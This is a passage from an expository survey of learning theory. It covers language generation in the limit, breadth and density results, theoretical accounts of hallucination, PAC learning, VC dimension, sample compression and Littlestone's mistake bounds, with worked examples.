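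Step 2 requires checking whether one infinite language contains another, which no program can decide in general. The algorithm instead compares the languages on only the first m strings, and raises m until the last language in the chain yields an unseen string. Raising m can only remove languages from the chain, so the last one changes at most t − 1 times and the search ends.

### Even numbers and some of the odd numbers

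Let E<sub>n</sub> be the set of all even natural numbers and the first n odd ones, so that E<sub>0</sub> = {0, 2, 4, ...} and E<sub>2</sub> = {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, ...}. Let D be the class consisting of every set E<sub>n</sub> and the set N of all natural numbers.

No learner can identify D from text. The sets E<sub>n</sub> form an infinite chain whose union is N, so Gold's adversary defeats every learner on D, as it does on C.

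But a generator that always outputs the smallest even number not yet seen is correct from the first step, because every language in D contains all the even numbers.

The general algorithm also succeeds, though it may make an error at first. Suppose the list is N, E<sub>0</sub>, E<sub>1</sub>, E<sub>2</sub>, ... and the text begins 0, 2, 4. At step 1 the algorithm considers only N and outputs 1, which is wrong if the target is E<sub>0</sub>. Then E<sub>0</sub> enters the chain, and the algorithm next outputs 4 and 6. If 3 comes next in the text, the algorithm discards E<sub>0</sub> and E<sub>1</sub>, moves to E<sub>2</sub> and outputs 1. This output must be in the target because every language in D that contains 3 also contains 1.

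A generator can meet the weaker criterion while missing much of the target. If the target is N, the even-number generator never produces an odd number. Nor can we tell from its success whether the target contains no odd numbers, a few, or all of them.

### How many examples a generator needs

Generation in the limit does not bound the number of examples a generator may need before its outputs are all valid. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) defines two stricter criteria, which require valid outputs after a certain number of distinct examples.

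| Criterion | What the wait may depend on | Which classes of infinite languages satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform generation | The class | Those with finite closure dimension |
| Non-uniform generation | The class and the target | Unions of a growing sequence of classes, each with finite closure dimension |
| Generation in the limit | The class, the target and the text | Those with compatible finite witnesses (explained below) |

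The closure dimension is the largest d for which some d distinct strings all belong to one language in the class but have a finite closure. After d + 1 distinct examples, the closure must be infinite, so the generator can keep outputting new strings from it. If there is no largest d, the adversary can present every string in an arbitrarily large finite closure. Any new string the generator then outputs is missing from some consistent language. The class D has closure dimension 0, since every closure contains the even numbers. Every finite class has a finite closure dimension, because its languages have only finitely many intersections.

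Li, Raman and Tewari give a class for which no uniform bound exists. They divide the positive integers into blocks {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on. Each language consists of one block and either all the even negative integers or all the odd ones. Once the adversary has shown a whole block of d numbers, two languages remain possible, and they share no other members, so any new output may be wrong. But if the target's block has d numbers, d + 1 distinct examples are enough, because at least one of them is negative.

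This class is non-uniformly generatable, and Li, Raman and Tewari show that the same is true of every countable class of infinite languages. The generator treats the first n languages as a finite class and increases n as examples accumulate. They also report Charikar and Pabbaraju's result that questions of the form "is this string in L<sub>i</sub>?" are enough for generation in the limit but not for non-uniform generation.

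Generation can fail completely for uncountable classes, such as the class of all infinite sets of numbers. At each step, the adversary can show the smallest number that neither side has used. Every number the generator outputs is then either a repeat or one that the adversary will never show, so the generator never produces a new member of the set that the adversary ends up listing.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, characterized the classes that are generatable in the limit and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language. A class is generatable if and only if each language L in it can be assigned a finite subset T(L), its witness, so that for every finite sample, the languages that contain the sample and whose witnesses lie inside it, if there are any, have infinitely many strings in common. Unlike Angluin's tell-tales, witnesses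 need not rule out smaller languages. In D, the empty set can serve as the witness for every language.

### Validity against breadth

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) measures coverage by letting the generator output a set of strings at each step. The generator achieves exact breadth if, from some point on, the set consists of all the strings of K not yet seen. It achieves approximate breadth if the set eventually contains only strings of K and misses only finitely many of them.

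They proved that exact breadth is possible for a countable class if and only if the class is identifiable from text. Exact breadth implies identifiability because adding the strings already seen to the generator's output set gives K itself, so one can check whether any string is in K. That amounts to having an informant, and enumeration from an informant identifies any countable class.

Approximate breadth requires a weaker form of Angluin's condition. Each language L must have a finite subset T such that any language in the class that contains T and lies properly inside L misses only finitely many strings of L. The class made up of N and every set that omits exactly one number meets this condition, even though N has no tell-tale in that class. D fails the condition because any finite set of numbers lies inside some E<sub>n</sub>, which misses infinitely many odd numbers. So no generator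 for D can guarantee that it will eventually cover all but finitely many of the target's strings. If the generator's output set must also eventually stop changing, approximate breadth becomes as hard as identification.

A generator can still cover a sizeable fraction of the language. Its coverage can be measured by putting the strings of K in a fixed order and taking the share of the first n that the generator produces before the text shows them. The lower density is the limit inferior of this share as n grows, roughly the highest level that the share eventually stays above. Kleinberg and Wei (2025) proved in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* that one algorithm generates in the limit from every countable collection with lower density at least 1/2, improving their earlier figure of 1/8. The algorithm of 2024 has density zero in some cases. No deterministic algorithm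 can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows K, because the adversary can keep showing the first string that neither side has used. When the target is N, the even-number generator can do worse, getting only about a quarter of N if the adversary mostly competes for even numbers and rarely shows odd ones.

In *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) reach 1/2 with a small change to the original algorithm. The modified algorithm widens the range of languages it considers only after its current guess has remained consistent with the text for an exponentially long time, so the strings it loses when the text contradicts a guess become negligible. If the adversary must fix the order of the text in advance, a randomised algorithm achieves 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, which is the best possible.

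The density theorem is consistent with the negative result for D because density counts outputs over the whole run, during which the text keeps revealing more of K. Exact breadth requires the generator to cover all of the remainder at a single moment, and approximate breadth requires it to cover nearly all.

### Wrong and missing examples

Generation in the limit is still possible when the text contains any finite number of wrong strings. One proof adds to the list every language of the form L<sub>i</sub> ∪ F, where F is a finite set of strings. The longer list is still countable, and a text for K with the wrong strings F is a correct text for K ∪ F. The original theorem therefore gives a generator that eventually outputs only unseen members of K ∪ F. Once all of F has appeared, these are members of K.

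Errors do increase the number of examples a generator may need. If the class consists of two disjoint infinite languages, one example is enough when all examples are correct. If up to k distinct strings may be wrong, the generator needs 2k + 1 distinct examples, because 2k could be split evenly between the languages, leaving both possible. Errors have a greater effect on breadth. Kleinberg and Wei cite a result by Bai and colleagues that finitely many wrong strings can make it impossible to generate all the rest of K.

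Kleinberg and Wei also let the text omit strings, as long as it shows an infinite subset of K. Generation is still possible for every countable collection. If the subset has lower density α in K, the generator can guarantee that its output has lower density at least α/2 in K. But it may be unable to name any candidate language contained in K. Suppose each language omits exactly one number, K omits an odd number z, and the text shows only even numbers. The text doesn't reveal z, but a generator that outputs ever larger numbers eventually passes it, and all its later outputs are in K.

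A third kind of bad data comes from the generator itself, when the adversary can feed its earlier outputs back to it as examples. *GenLimitLib* (2026) gives three languages for which no deterministic generator is guaranteed, under these conditions, to eventually propose only candidates contained in the target, even with unlimited memory.

Generation can also fail on clean data if the data are less direct than a text. With the unlabelled pairs that Li and colleagues studied, two disjoint languages can produce the same data, in which case no output is valid for both.

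### The cost of generation

Every finite class has a uniform bound on the number of examples needed, but *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) proves that no program can compute such a bound from the grammars of two infinite context-free languages. From any Turing machine, the paper constructs two grammars whose languages share exactly 2<sup>t</sup> strings if the machine halts after t steps. An adversary can show all the shared strings, after which every new output is wrong for at least one language, so a correct bound must exceed 2<sup>t</sup>. A program that computed the bound would therefore give an upper limit on how long the machine could run before halting, which would solve the halting problem. *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise* (2026) extends the result to every fixed level of noise.

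For regular languages the bound is computable but enormous. If the class has k languages over an alphabet of a letters, each recognised by a finite automaton with at most s states, then a<sup>M</sup> distinct examples are enough, where M = s<sup>k</sup>. With two letters, three languages and ten states, the bound is 2<sup>1000</sup> examples. Arenas and colleagues construct families for which the number of examples required grows nearly as fast as this double-exponential bound. Even the pattern languages, which are identifiable from text, can require exponentially many examples for uniform generation.

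These are worst-case figures for guaranteed success, and a generator may produce valid strings much sooner. But they show that even when generation is always possible in the limit, guaranteeing success can take longer than anyone could wait.

### Hallucination in language models

Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare their generator's early errors to hallucination, because the invalid strings belong to a language that fits the data but isn't the target language. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the model.

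In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) let K represent the facts of the world and draw the training strings from it at random. They prove that if a collection isn't identifiable from text, no model that writes one token at a time can reliably learn, for every K in the collection, to output all the unseen strings of K and nothing else. On a pessimistic reading, a model with breadth, which covers everything true, must therefore sometimes hallucinate by outputting something false. Negative examples make it possible to avoid this for every countable collection, so they suggest that feedback after the main training could reduce hallucination without narrowing the range of outputs.

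The optimistic reading is that hallucination is avoidable. A generator for any countable collection of languages eventually stops producing invalid strings and can still cover half the language. Kleinberg and Wei see this as theoretical support for the evidence that training can reduce both hallucination and mode collapse (a very narrow range of outputs) together.

Both sets of theorems are correct, and they conflict only if a useful model must be able to say everything that is true. A generator can avoid the pessimistic theorem by leaving out doubtful strings, but a user's prompt can make that impossible. In an example from Kleinberg and Mullainathan, two languages both contain every string that begins with *a*. One also contains the odd-length strings that begin with *b*, and the other contains the even-length ones. A generator that has seen only strings beginning with *a*, however many,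 can only guess when a user asks it to continue from *b*.

Neither reading predicts how often an actual model will hallucinate. The optimistic theorem sets no bound on when errors stop and provides no way to tell that they have, while training ends after a finite amount of data. The pessimistic theorem concerns which strings a model can output, however rarely. Models of the standard design give every token a positive probability, so they count as hallucinating by this definition even if they would almost never produce a falsehood. The theorem proves only that each model fails on some language in the collection, which may not be the one it was trained on. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas also do not count arithmetic mistakes or false statements learned from errors in the training data as hallucinations.

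A criterion based on rates would be closer to what users care about. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) moves toward one by allowing invalid outputs to continue forever but setting minimum levels for precision (the share of outputs that are valid) and recall (the share of the language that the generator covers).

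## Probably approximately correct learning

A learner that succeeds in the limit may need any number of examples, and it can't detect when it has finished. PAC learning sets the number of examples in advance. In exchange, the hypothesis may be slightly wrong, and the learner may occasionally fail because its examples were unrepresentative.

### The definition

Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the definition in its modern form. Leaving running time aside, a class C is PAC learnable if there are a learner A and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every target c in C, every probability distribution D on the possible examples, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, the following holds. If A receives m(ε, δ) independent draws from D, each with the label that c gives it, then with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs a hypothesis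 h with

P(h(x) ≠ c(x)) ≤ ε,

where x is a new draw from D.

The learner knows C, ε and δ, but neither c nor D.

The error allowance ε is necessary because a finite sample may omit very rare cases. The failure probability δ is necessary because even common cases can be missing from an unlucky sample. The same distribution supplies the examples and determines how much each mistake counts, so a case that the learner is unlikely to see in training is equally unlikely to come up later.

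Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) used a slightly different definition. The learner received random examples that were all positive, and it could also ask an oracle whether an example it chose was positive. Its hypothesis could miss some positive examples but could never accept a negative one. A single parameter h set both the allowed error and the allowed probability of failure to 1/h. Valiant noted that two parameters would be more precise and that two-sided errors might suit other problems, and the modern definition makes both changes.

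Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn of marbles. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample reveals little about the rest. But if there are only S types, in unknown proportions, then after 2h(S + ln h) draws the types not yet drawn make up at most a fraction 1/h of the urn, with probability at least 1 − 1/h. With ten types and h = 100, fewer than 3,000 draws are enough, however many marbles the urn holds.

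Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time. The number of examples a learner needs (the statistical question) is separate from the time it takes to learn from them (the computational question), and cryptography gives reason to think that some classes need few examples but have no fast learner. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues first answered the statistical question for learners that could be any function, then asked which of those learners a fast program could carry out. The rest of this section concerns the number of examples.

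### How many examples are enough

The running example C consists of the initial segments I<sub>n</sub> = {0, 1, ..., n} and the set N of all numbers. A simple learner outputs I<sub>m</sub>, where m is the largest positive example, or I<sub>0</sub> if there are no positive examples. This hypothesis is always a subset of the target, so the learner misclassifies only members of the target larger than m.

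Take any target and any distribution, and let k be the largest number such that the members of the target from k upwards have total probability at least ε. (If there is no such k, the whole target has probability below ε, and the learner can't go wrong.) One positive example that is k or larger is enough, because the members that the hypothesis then misses have total probability below ε. Each draw fails to provide such an example with probability at most 1 − ε, so all m draws fail with probability at most

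(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup> ≤ e<sup>−εm</sup>.

This is at most δ once m reaches (1/ε) ln(1/δ). For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that gives 30 examples.

The learner succeeds when N is the target, even though it never guesses N. For example, if each number n has probability 1/2<sup>n+1</sup>, the hypothesis I<sub>3</sub> is wrong about infinitely many numbers, but their total probability is only 1/16.

Thirty examples is close to the minimum. Let the number 0 have probability slightly below 0.9 and the number 5 probability slightly above 0.1. In 28 draws, the chance of seeing only 0 is about 5.2 percent. A learner that has seen only 0 has the same data whether the target is I<sub>0</sub> or I<sub>5</sub>, so its guess about 5 is wrong for one of them. On that target, its error exceeds 0.1 with probability above 0.05. Blumer and colleagues use this argument to show that every class except some trivial ones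 needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples.

Their first example is the concept of a man of medium build, which they define as a man who weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5 feet 4 inches and 6 feet tall. On a graph of height against weight, these limits form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. The learner outputs the smallest such rectangle that contains all the positive examples.

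Again the hypothesis lies inside the target. Consider a strip along each side of the target, inside it and just wide enough to have probability at least ε/4. If every strip contains an example, the part of the target outside the hypothesis has probability less than ε. A given strip contains no example with probability at most (1 − ε/4)<sup>m</sup>, so the chance that at least one of the four contains none is at most 4e<sup>−εm/4</sup>. This is at most δ once m reaches (4/ε) ln(4/δ), which is 176 for the same ε and δ. Boxes in n dimensions have 2n faces, so (2n/ε) ln(2n/δ) examples are enough.

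Both arguments rely on geometry, but counting is enough for a finite class. A hypothesis with error above ε agrees with m random examples with probability less than e<sup>−εm</sup>, so the chance that any such hypothesis in the class survives is at most |C|e<sup>−εm</sup>. Any learner that outputs a member of the class agreeing with all the data therefore succeeds after (1/ε) ln(|C|/δ) examples. Because this number grows only with the logarithm of the class size, 140 examples are enough for the 59,049 rules for recognising lions from ten attributes. A fast program can learn the rule by starting with all twenty conditions (each attribute and its negation) and crossing out every condition that some lion in the sample fails to meet.

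Counting concepts gives no bound for C or for the rectangles, since both classes are infinite. Yet both can be learned from modest samples, so something other than the number of concepts must determine how hard a class is to learn.

### VC dimension

A class shatters a set of points if it contains a concept for every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

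The class C shatters {5}, because I<sub>0</sub> excludes 5 and I<sub>5</sub> includes it. It shatters no pair of numbers, because a segment that contains the larger number must also contain the smaller one. So C has VC dimension 1. The rectangles shatter four points arranged in a diamond, because a rectangle can include or exclude each point independently of the others. They cannot shatter any set of five points, because four of the points are enough to fix the sides of the smallest rectangle around all five, and any rectangle that contains those four also contains the fifth.

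| Class | VC dimension | Why no larger set works |
|---|---|---|
| Initial segments and N | 1 | No segment contains the larger of two numbers without the smaller |
| Intervals on a line | 2 | No interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one |
| Half-planes | 3 | Some way of dividing any four points into two groups has no straight line between the groups |
| Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes | 4 | Four of any five points fix a rectangle that contains the fifth |
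| Unions of up to s intervals | 2s | No such union contains every other one of 2s + 1 points, starting with the first, and leaves out the rest |
| Unions of any finite number of intervals | Infinite | There is no limit |

Shattering d points requires 2<sup>d</sup> different concepts, so a finite class has VC dimension at most log<sub>2</sub>|C|. The dimension can be much smaller than this bound. For example, a class of a million initial segments has dimension 1.

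### The characterisation theorem

Building on Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work from the 1970s, Blumer and colleagues proved that a class satisfying a technical condition explained below is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, every learner that outputs a member of the class agreeing with all the examples succeeds when the number of examples is at least the larger of (4/ε) log<sub>2</sub>(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log<sub>2</sub>(13/ε).

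For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 562 examples for C and 2,248 for the rectangles, compared with 30 and 176 from the direct arguments. The general figures are larger because they hold for every class of the same dimension and every consistent learner (one whose hypothesis fits all the data).

A finite dimension is enough because it limits the number of ways a class can label m points. The growth function of a class is the largest number of labellings it can give to any m points. For C it is m + 1, since only the position of the cut-off matters, so C can label 30 points in only 31 of about a billion possible ways. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that a class of dimension d can give m points at most (m + 1)<sup>d</sup> labellings. The growth function therefore either equals 2<sup>m</sup> for every m or is bounded by a polynomial.

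The proof then has to bound the chance that some hypothesis fits all m examples and yet has error above ε. It does so in three steps:

1. Imagine a second sample of m examples. A hypothesis with error above ε will probably make mistakes on it. For m of at least 2/ε, the chance of at least εm/2 mistakes is more than one half. So the event to be bounded is at most twice as likely as the event that some hypothesis makes no mistakes on the first sample and at least εm/2 on the second.
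2. Only the 2m points in the two samples now matter. Hypotheses that label these points alike count as one, so the infinite class shrinks to at most (2m + 1)<sup>d</sup> cases.
3. Independent draws are equally likely in any order, so one can shuffle the 2m points before dividing them into halves. For any one case, the chance that every mistake falls in the second half is at most 2<sup>−εm/2</sup>.

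Together these give a failure probability of at most 2(2m + 1)<sup>d</sup> · 2<sup>−εm/2</sup>. The exponential factor shrinks faster than the polynomial factor grows, so the bound tends to zero as m increases. For C with ε = 0.1, it is below 4 percent at 300 examples.

A more general version of the argument gives uniform convergence, which means that with high probability the error rate on the sample is close to the true error rate for every hypothesis in the class at once. The law of large numbers guarantees this for one hypothesis chosen in advance. A learner chooses its hypothesis after looking at the data, so it needs the guarantee for all of them.

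The converse is simpler to prove. Suppose the class shatters a set of d points, and let the distribution be uniform on that set. After m examples, the learner has seen at most m of the points. For each unseen point, half of the labellings that fit the data assign "yes" and half assign "no", so any prediction is wrong for half of them. Averaged over all 2<sup>d</sup> labellings, the learner's error is at least (d − m)/(2d). After d/2 examples, the learner's expected error is therefore at least 1/4 for some target in the class.

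A learner that meets the PAC criterion with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 has expected error of at most 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.145, so it needs at least 0.71d examples. If the VC dimension is infinite, the class shatters sets of every size, and no fixed number of examples is enough. The argument applies to every function from data to hypotheses, including uncomputable functions and those that output hypotheses outside the class. Blumer and colleagues also cite an improved lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε) for small ε and δ, which shows that the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to d/ε.

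### The measurability condition

The proof assigns probabilities to events such as "some hypothesis fits the first sample and fails on the second". On the real line, some sets are so irregular that no probability can be consistently assigned to them. Blumer and colleagues therefore require the class to be "well behaved", meaning that the events in the proof have probabilities. Every class on a countable domain such as N meets this requirement, and they note that virtually any class of practical interest does too.

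Their example of a class that violates the condition uses the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. Under this hypothesis, the numbers from 0 to 1 can be ordered so that only countably many come before any given one. The concepts are the "tails" of this order (everything from some point on) and the empty set. These form a chain, so the VC dimension is 1, as it is for C. Let the target be the empty set and the distribution uniform, so that all examples are negative. A learner that outputs the largest tail containing none of its examples is consistent. But its hypothesis omits only countably many numbers, which have total probability zero, so its error is 1 however many examples it receives.

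*A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* gives a similar example without the continuum hypothesis, so the condition can't simply be dropped. *PAC learnability versus VC dimension* (2011) proves that PAC learnability is equivalent to finite VC dimension for every class, assuming Martin's axiom, which is weaker than the continuum hypothesis. Under that assumption, the irregular classes still have some successful learner, but not every consistent learner is guaranteed to succeed.

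### When no concept in the class fits

The definition so far assumes that some concept in the class labels every example correctly. This assumption may fail in practice, because real labels may contain mistakes and the true rule may lie outside the class. Agnostic PAC learning drops it. Labelled examples are drawn from an arbitrary distribution on example-label pairs, and with probability at least 1 − δ the learner must output a hypothesis whose error is at most ε above that of the best concept in the class.

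When uniform convergence holds, a learner can choose the concept with the fewest mistakes on the sample. If every concept's error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of its true error rate, the chosen concept's true error rate is within ε of the best concept's. A finite VC dimension is therefore enough here too. It is also necessary, because the original problem is the special case in which the best concept has error zero.

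Agnostic learning requires a larger sample. In the original setting, a single mistake rules a hypothesis out, and a hypothesis with error ε makes one about every 1/ε examples. In the agnostic setting, every hypothesis makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare error rates. The random fluctuation in an observed rate shrinks only as 1/√m, so distinguishing two rates that differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε<sup>2</sup> examples. With δ = 0.05, ruling out a single hypothesis takes 30 examples if its error is above 0.1, and 300 if its error is above 0.01. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, estimating its error rate takes 185 examples to be within 0.1 and 18,445 to be within 0.01.

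*Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sharp sample size for uniform convergence over a class of dimension d is of the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε<sup>2</sup>.

The agnostic guarantee limits a learner's error only relative to the best hypothesis in the class. Suppose the target is the set of even numbers, the distribution is uniform on 0 to 9, and the class is C. The best segments, such as I<sub>0</sub> and I<sub>4</sub>, misclassify four of the ten numbers. A learner that meets the agnostic criterion with ε = 0.1 may therefore have an error of 50 percent, which is no better than tossing a coin.

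Many learners predict a quantity, such as a price or a probability, so their hypotheses take real values. The corresponding measure is the fat-shattering dimension, which depends on a scale γ. A class fat-shatters a set of points if each point can be given a fixed threshold so that, for every combination of "above" and "below" across the points, some function in the class is on the chosen side of each threshold by at least γ/2. Alon and colleagues showed in October 2026 that if this dimension is a finite d at scale γ, then order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε<sup>2</sup> examples are enough to estimate the averages of all the functions at once to within γ + ε. Earlier bounds either required more examples by logarithmic factors or had a larger multiple of γ in the error.

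In general, the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ alone cannot guarantee an error smaller than γ. For example, the class of all functions with values strictly between 0 and γ has dimension 0 at that scale, because none of them varies by as much as γ. But for any sample from a continuous distribution, one of these functions is close to 0 at every sampled point and close to γ everywhere else, so its sample average differs from its true mean by almost γ. The result thus settles how many examples uniform convergence needs for real-valued classes in the worst case, and the rate is the same as for yes-or-no concepts.

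### Sample compression

The rectangle learner and the learner for C both output hypotheses that depend on only a few examples. The smallest rectangle around the positive examples depends on at most four of them, one for each side, and the segment I<sub>m</sub> depends on one. In 1986 Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth formalized this property as a sample compression scheme. A scheme consists of a compressor, which selects a few of the labelled examples and may add a short string of bits, and a reconstructor, which turns these into a hypothesis that fits the whole sample. The size of the selection must have a limit that does not depend on the sample size.

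A class with such a scheme is PAC learnable. For any fixed choice of which examples to keep, the reconstruction does not use the others, so they serve as a fresh test of the hypothesis. A hypothesis with error above ε passes a test of m − k examples with probability less than (1 − ε)<sup>m−k</sup>, and the number of ways to keep k examples grows only polynomially in m. For C, where k = 1, there are m + 1 ways to keep at most one example, so the failure probability when ε = 0.1 is at most (m + 1)(0.9)<sup>m−1</sup>, which falls below 0.05 at 70 examples.

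Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether the converse holds, meaning that every class of finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme whose size depends only on d. In 1995 Sally Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that a size proportional to d is enough. Shay Moran and Amir Yehudayoff proved the converse in 2016, but their schemes had size exponential in d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reduced the size to order d<sup>2</sup> log<sup>2</sup> d examples and order d log<sup>2</sup> d extra bits.

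In their scheme, the hypothesis is a weighted vote among concepts, and the message must specify which concepts vote and with what weights. The compressor and reconstructor fix an order of all the concepts before seeing any data. The compressor then selects some points from the sample, whose labels are not needed at this stage. For each labelling of those points that the class allows, the reconstructor takes the first concept in the order with that labelling. By the growth-function bound, k points specify at most (k + 1)<sup>d</sup> concepts. About d log d more labelled examples determine the weights, through an algorithm that repeatedly shifts weight away from concepts that misclassified the latest example. Most of the proof shows that one can choose the unlabelled points so that some weighting of these concepts classifies every example in the sample correctly.

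An AI system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof autonomously, for about $344. Its first scheme had size roughly d<sup>16</sup>, which it improved in stages. The human authors then simplified the proof.

The theorem settles the weaker form of the conjecture, in which the size is polynomial in d. The linear form remains open, as Chernikov (2026) notes in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes*. Some classes need at least d examples, and nobody knows of a class of yes-or-no concepts that needs more. The theorem does not reduce the number of examples needed for learning because, as Cai and colleagues point out, the optimal number was already known to be of order d/ε for fixed δ. It also does not bound the time needed to find the selection or reconstruct the hypothesis.

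The weighted vote may also lie outside the class. For every class of finite VC dimension, Chernikov constructs schemes whose reconstructed hypothesis always belongs to the class, but their size is exponential in d.

The equivalence between learning and compression is specific to concepts that give every point one of two labels. Cai and colleagues cite a class with infinitely many possible labels that is PAC learnable but has no compression scheme of bounded size.

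### What the guarantee assumes

Every proof above uses the independence of the examples to multiply their chances of missing something. If every draw appeared ten times in a row, as nearly identical frames do in a video, 300 examples would carry no more information than 30 independent ones. If one draw repeated forever, the chance of missing a region of probability ε would stay at 1 − ε however many examples the learner saw.

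In the definition, the training and test examples also come from the same distribution. Servedio compares a learner tested on a different distribution to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. Suppose the target is I<sub>500</sub>, the training examples are all between 0 and 10, and the test examples are uniform on 11 to 1,000. The learner for C outputs at most I<sub>10</sub>. It makes no errors on the training distribution once it has seen the number 10, but it is wrong on 490 of the 990 test numbers. A weaker guarantee survives a moderate change in distribution. If no event is more than K times as probable in testing as in training, an error of at most ε on the training distribution becomes an error of at most Kε on the test distribution.

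A third assumption is that the class is fixed before the data arrive. Some restriction is unavoidable, because if every labelling of an infinite domain is a possible target, the VC dimension is infinite. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, discussed later, is related. The restriction must come before the data because otherwise one could pick a single function that fits the sample and declare it the entire class. That class has dimension 0, but its bound is meaningless because the class was chosen to fit the data. Large neural networks present a different difficulty, since their classes are so rich that the bounds often guarantee little at realistic sample sizes.

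Finally, the number of examples must work for every distribution. This makes a positive result very strong, because the user need not know anything about where the data come from, but it makes a negative result weaker than it sounds. For example, the class of all sets of natural numbers has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable. Yet if a learner memorises the labels it has seen and answers "no" to everything else, its error tends to zero under any one distribution, because the total probability of the numbers it has not seen tends to zero. Some number of examples is therefore enough for each distribution, but no single number is enough for all of them, because an adversary who knows the number can spread the probability evenly over a much larger set.

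The bound on sample size must also hold for every target in the class. Finite unions of intervals are not PAC learnable, but only because a target can have any number of intervals. Blumer and colleagues give a practical learner for them whose sample size grows with the number of intervals in the target, so a union of three intervals needs few examples.

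## Mistake bounds, queries and distribution-dependent rates

A PAC learner receives random examples, cannot choose them, and must succeed with the same number of examples for every distribution. Three other models each change one of these conditions. In online learning an adversary picks the examples, in query learning the learner can ask questions, and in universal learning the number of examples needed may depend on the distribution.

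### Learning with a bounded number of mistakes

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied learners that have no separate training phase. In each round the learner receives an example, predicts its label and then finds out the correct one. An adversary chooses the examples and can make up the labels as it goes along, provided that some concept in the class fits all of them. The learner succeeds if it makes at most M mistakes however many rounds there are, where M is fixed in advance. The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes occur, because the adversary can repeat one example any number of times before showing a new one.

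Every finite class has a mistake bound. The halving algorithm keeps a list of the concepts that agree with all the labels so far and predicts by majority vote. Each mistake removes at least half the list, so a class of K concepts allows at most log<sub>2</sub> K mistakes. For the 1,024 initial segments from I<sub>0</sub> = {0} to I<sub>1023</sub> = {0, 1, ..., 1023}, the bound is 10 mistakes.

No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes on these segments. The adversary first asks whether 512 is in the target segment. Half the segments contain 512, so the adversary can declare either prediction wrong and still have 512 candidates left. It then asks about 768 if the target contains 512, or 256 if it doesn't, and keeps halving the candidates this way until one segment is left after ten mistakes.

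The adversary's plan forms a mistake tree. Each branching point holds an example and has one branch for the label "no" and one for "yes". For every path down the tree, some concept in the class gives all the labels along it. The tree is complete if all its paths have the same length, which is its depth. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of its deepest complete mistake tree, or infinity if there is no deepest one.

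The best mistake bound for a deterministic learner equals the Littlestone dimension. To force that many mistakes, an adversary starts at the top of the tree and always takes the branch that contradicts the prediction. To make no more than that many, a learner can use Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm:

1. Divide the remaining concepts into those that contain the new example and those that don't.
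2. Work out the Littlestone dimension of each group.
3. Predict the label given by the group with the larger dimension (either label if they tie).

If the remaining concepts have dimension d, the two groups can't both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the new example would give a tree of depth d + 1. Each wrong prediction therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, so the learner can make at most d more mistakes. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* includes a computer-checked proof of the theorem.

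Littlestone gives a class of nine concepts on which the halving algorithm is not optimal. Five of them each contain a different single point from 1 to 5. The other four contain 6 and either, both or neither of 7 and 8. If the first example is 6, the halving algorithm predicts "no" because five of the nine concepts exclude it. If this is wrong, 7 and 8 can each cause another mistake, making three in all. The optimal algorithm predicts "yes", and if this is wrong, the remaining five concepts can cause only one more mistake.

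The Littlestone dimension is at least as large as the VC dimension, because a shattered set of d points gives a complete tree of depth d that uses the same point at every node on a level. It can be much larger. The 1,024 segments have VC dimension 1 and Littlestone dimension 10. The running example C (all the initial segments and N) also has VC dimension 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite because it contains the first 2<sup>n</sup> segments for every n. So C is PAC learnable but has no mistake bound.

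A learner can still guarantee that its mistakes on C eventually stop. It predicts "yes" until this is wrong for some number k. Only the k segments I<sub>0</sub>, ..., I<sub>k−1</sub> can then be the target, so the halving algorithm makes at most log<sub>2</sub> k further mistakes. If k is 1,024, the total is at most 11, including the first mistake. The adversary can make k as large as it likes, but its choice of k limits the number of remaining mistakes. The learner that predicts with I<sub>m</sub>, where m is the largest positive example so far, suffices for PAC learning but lacks this guarantee. If the target is N and the examples are 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., it is wrong about every number after 0.

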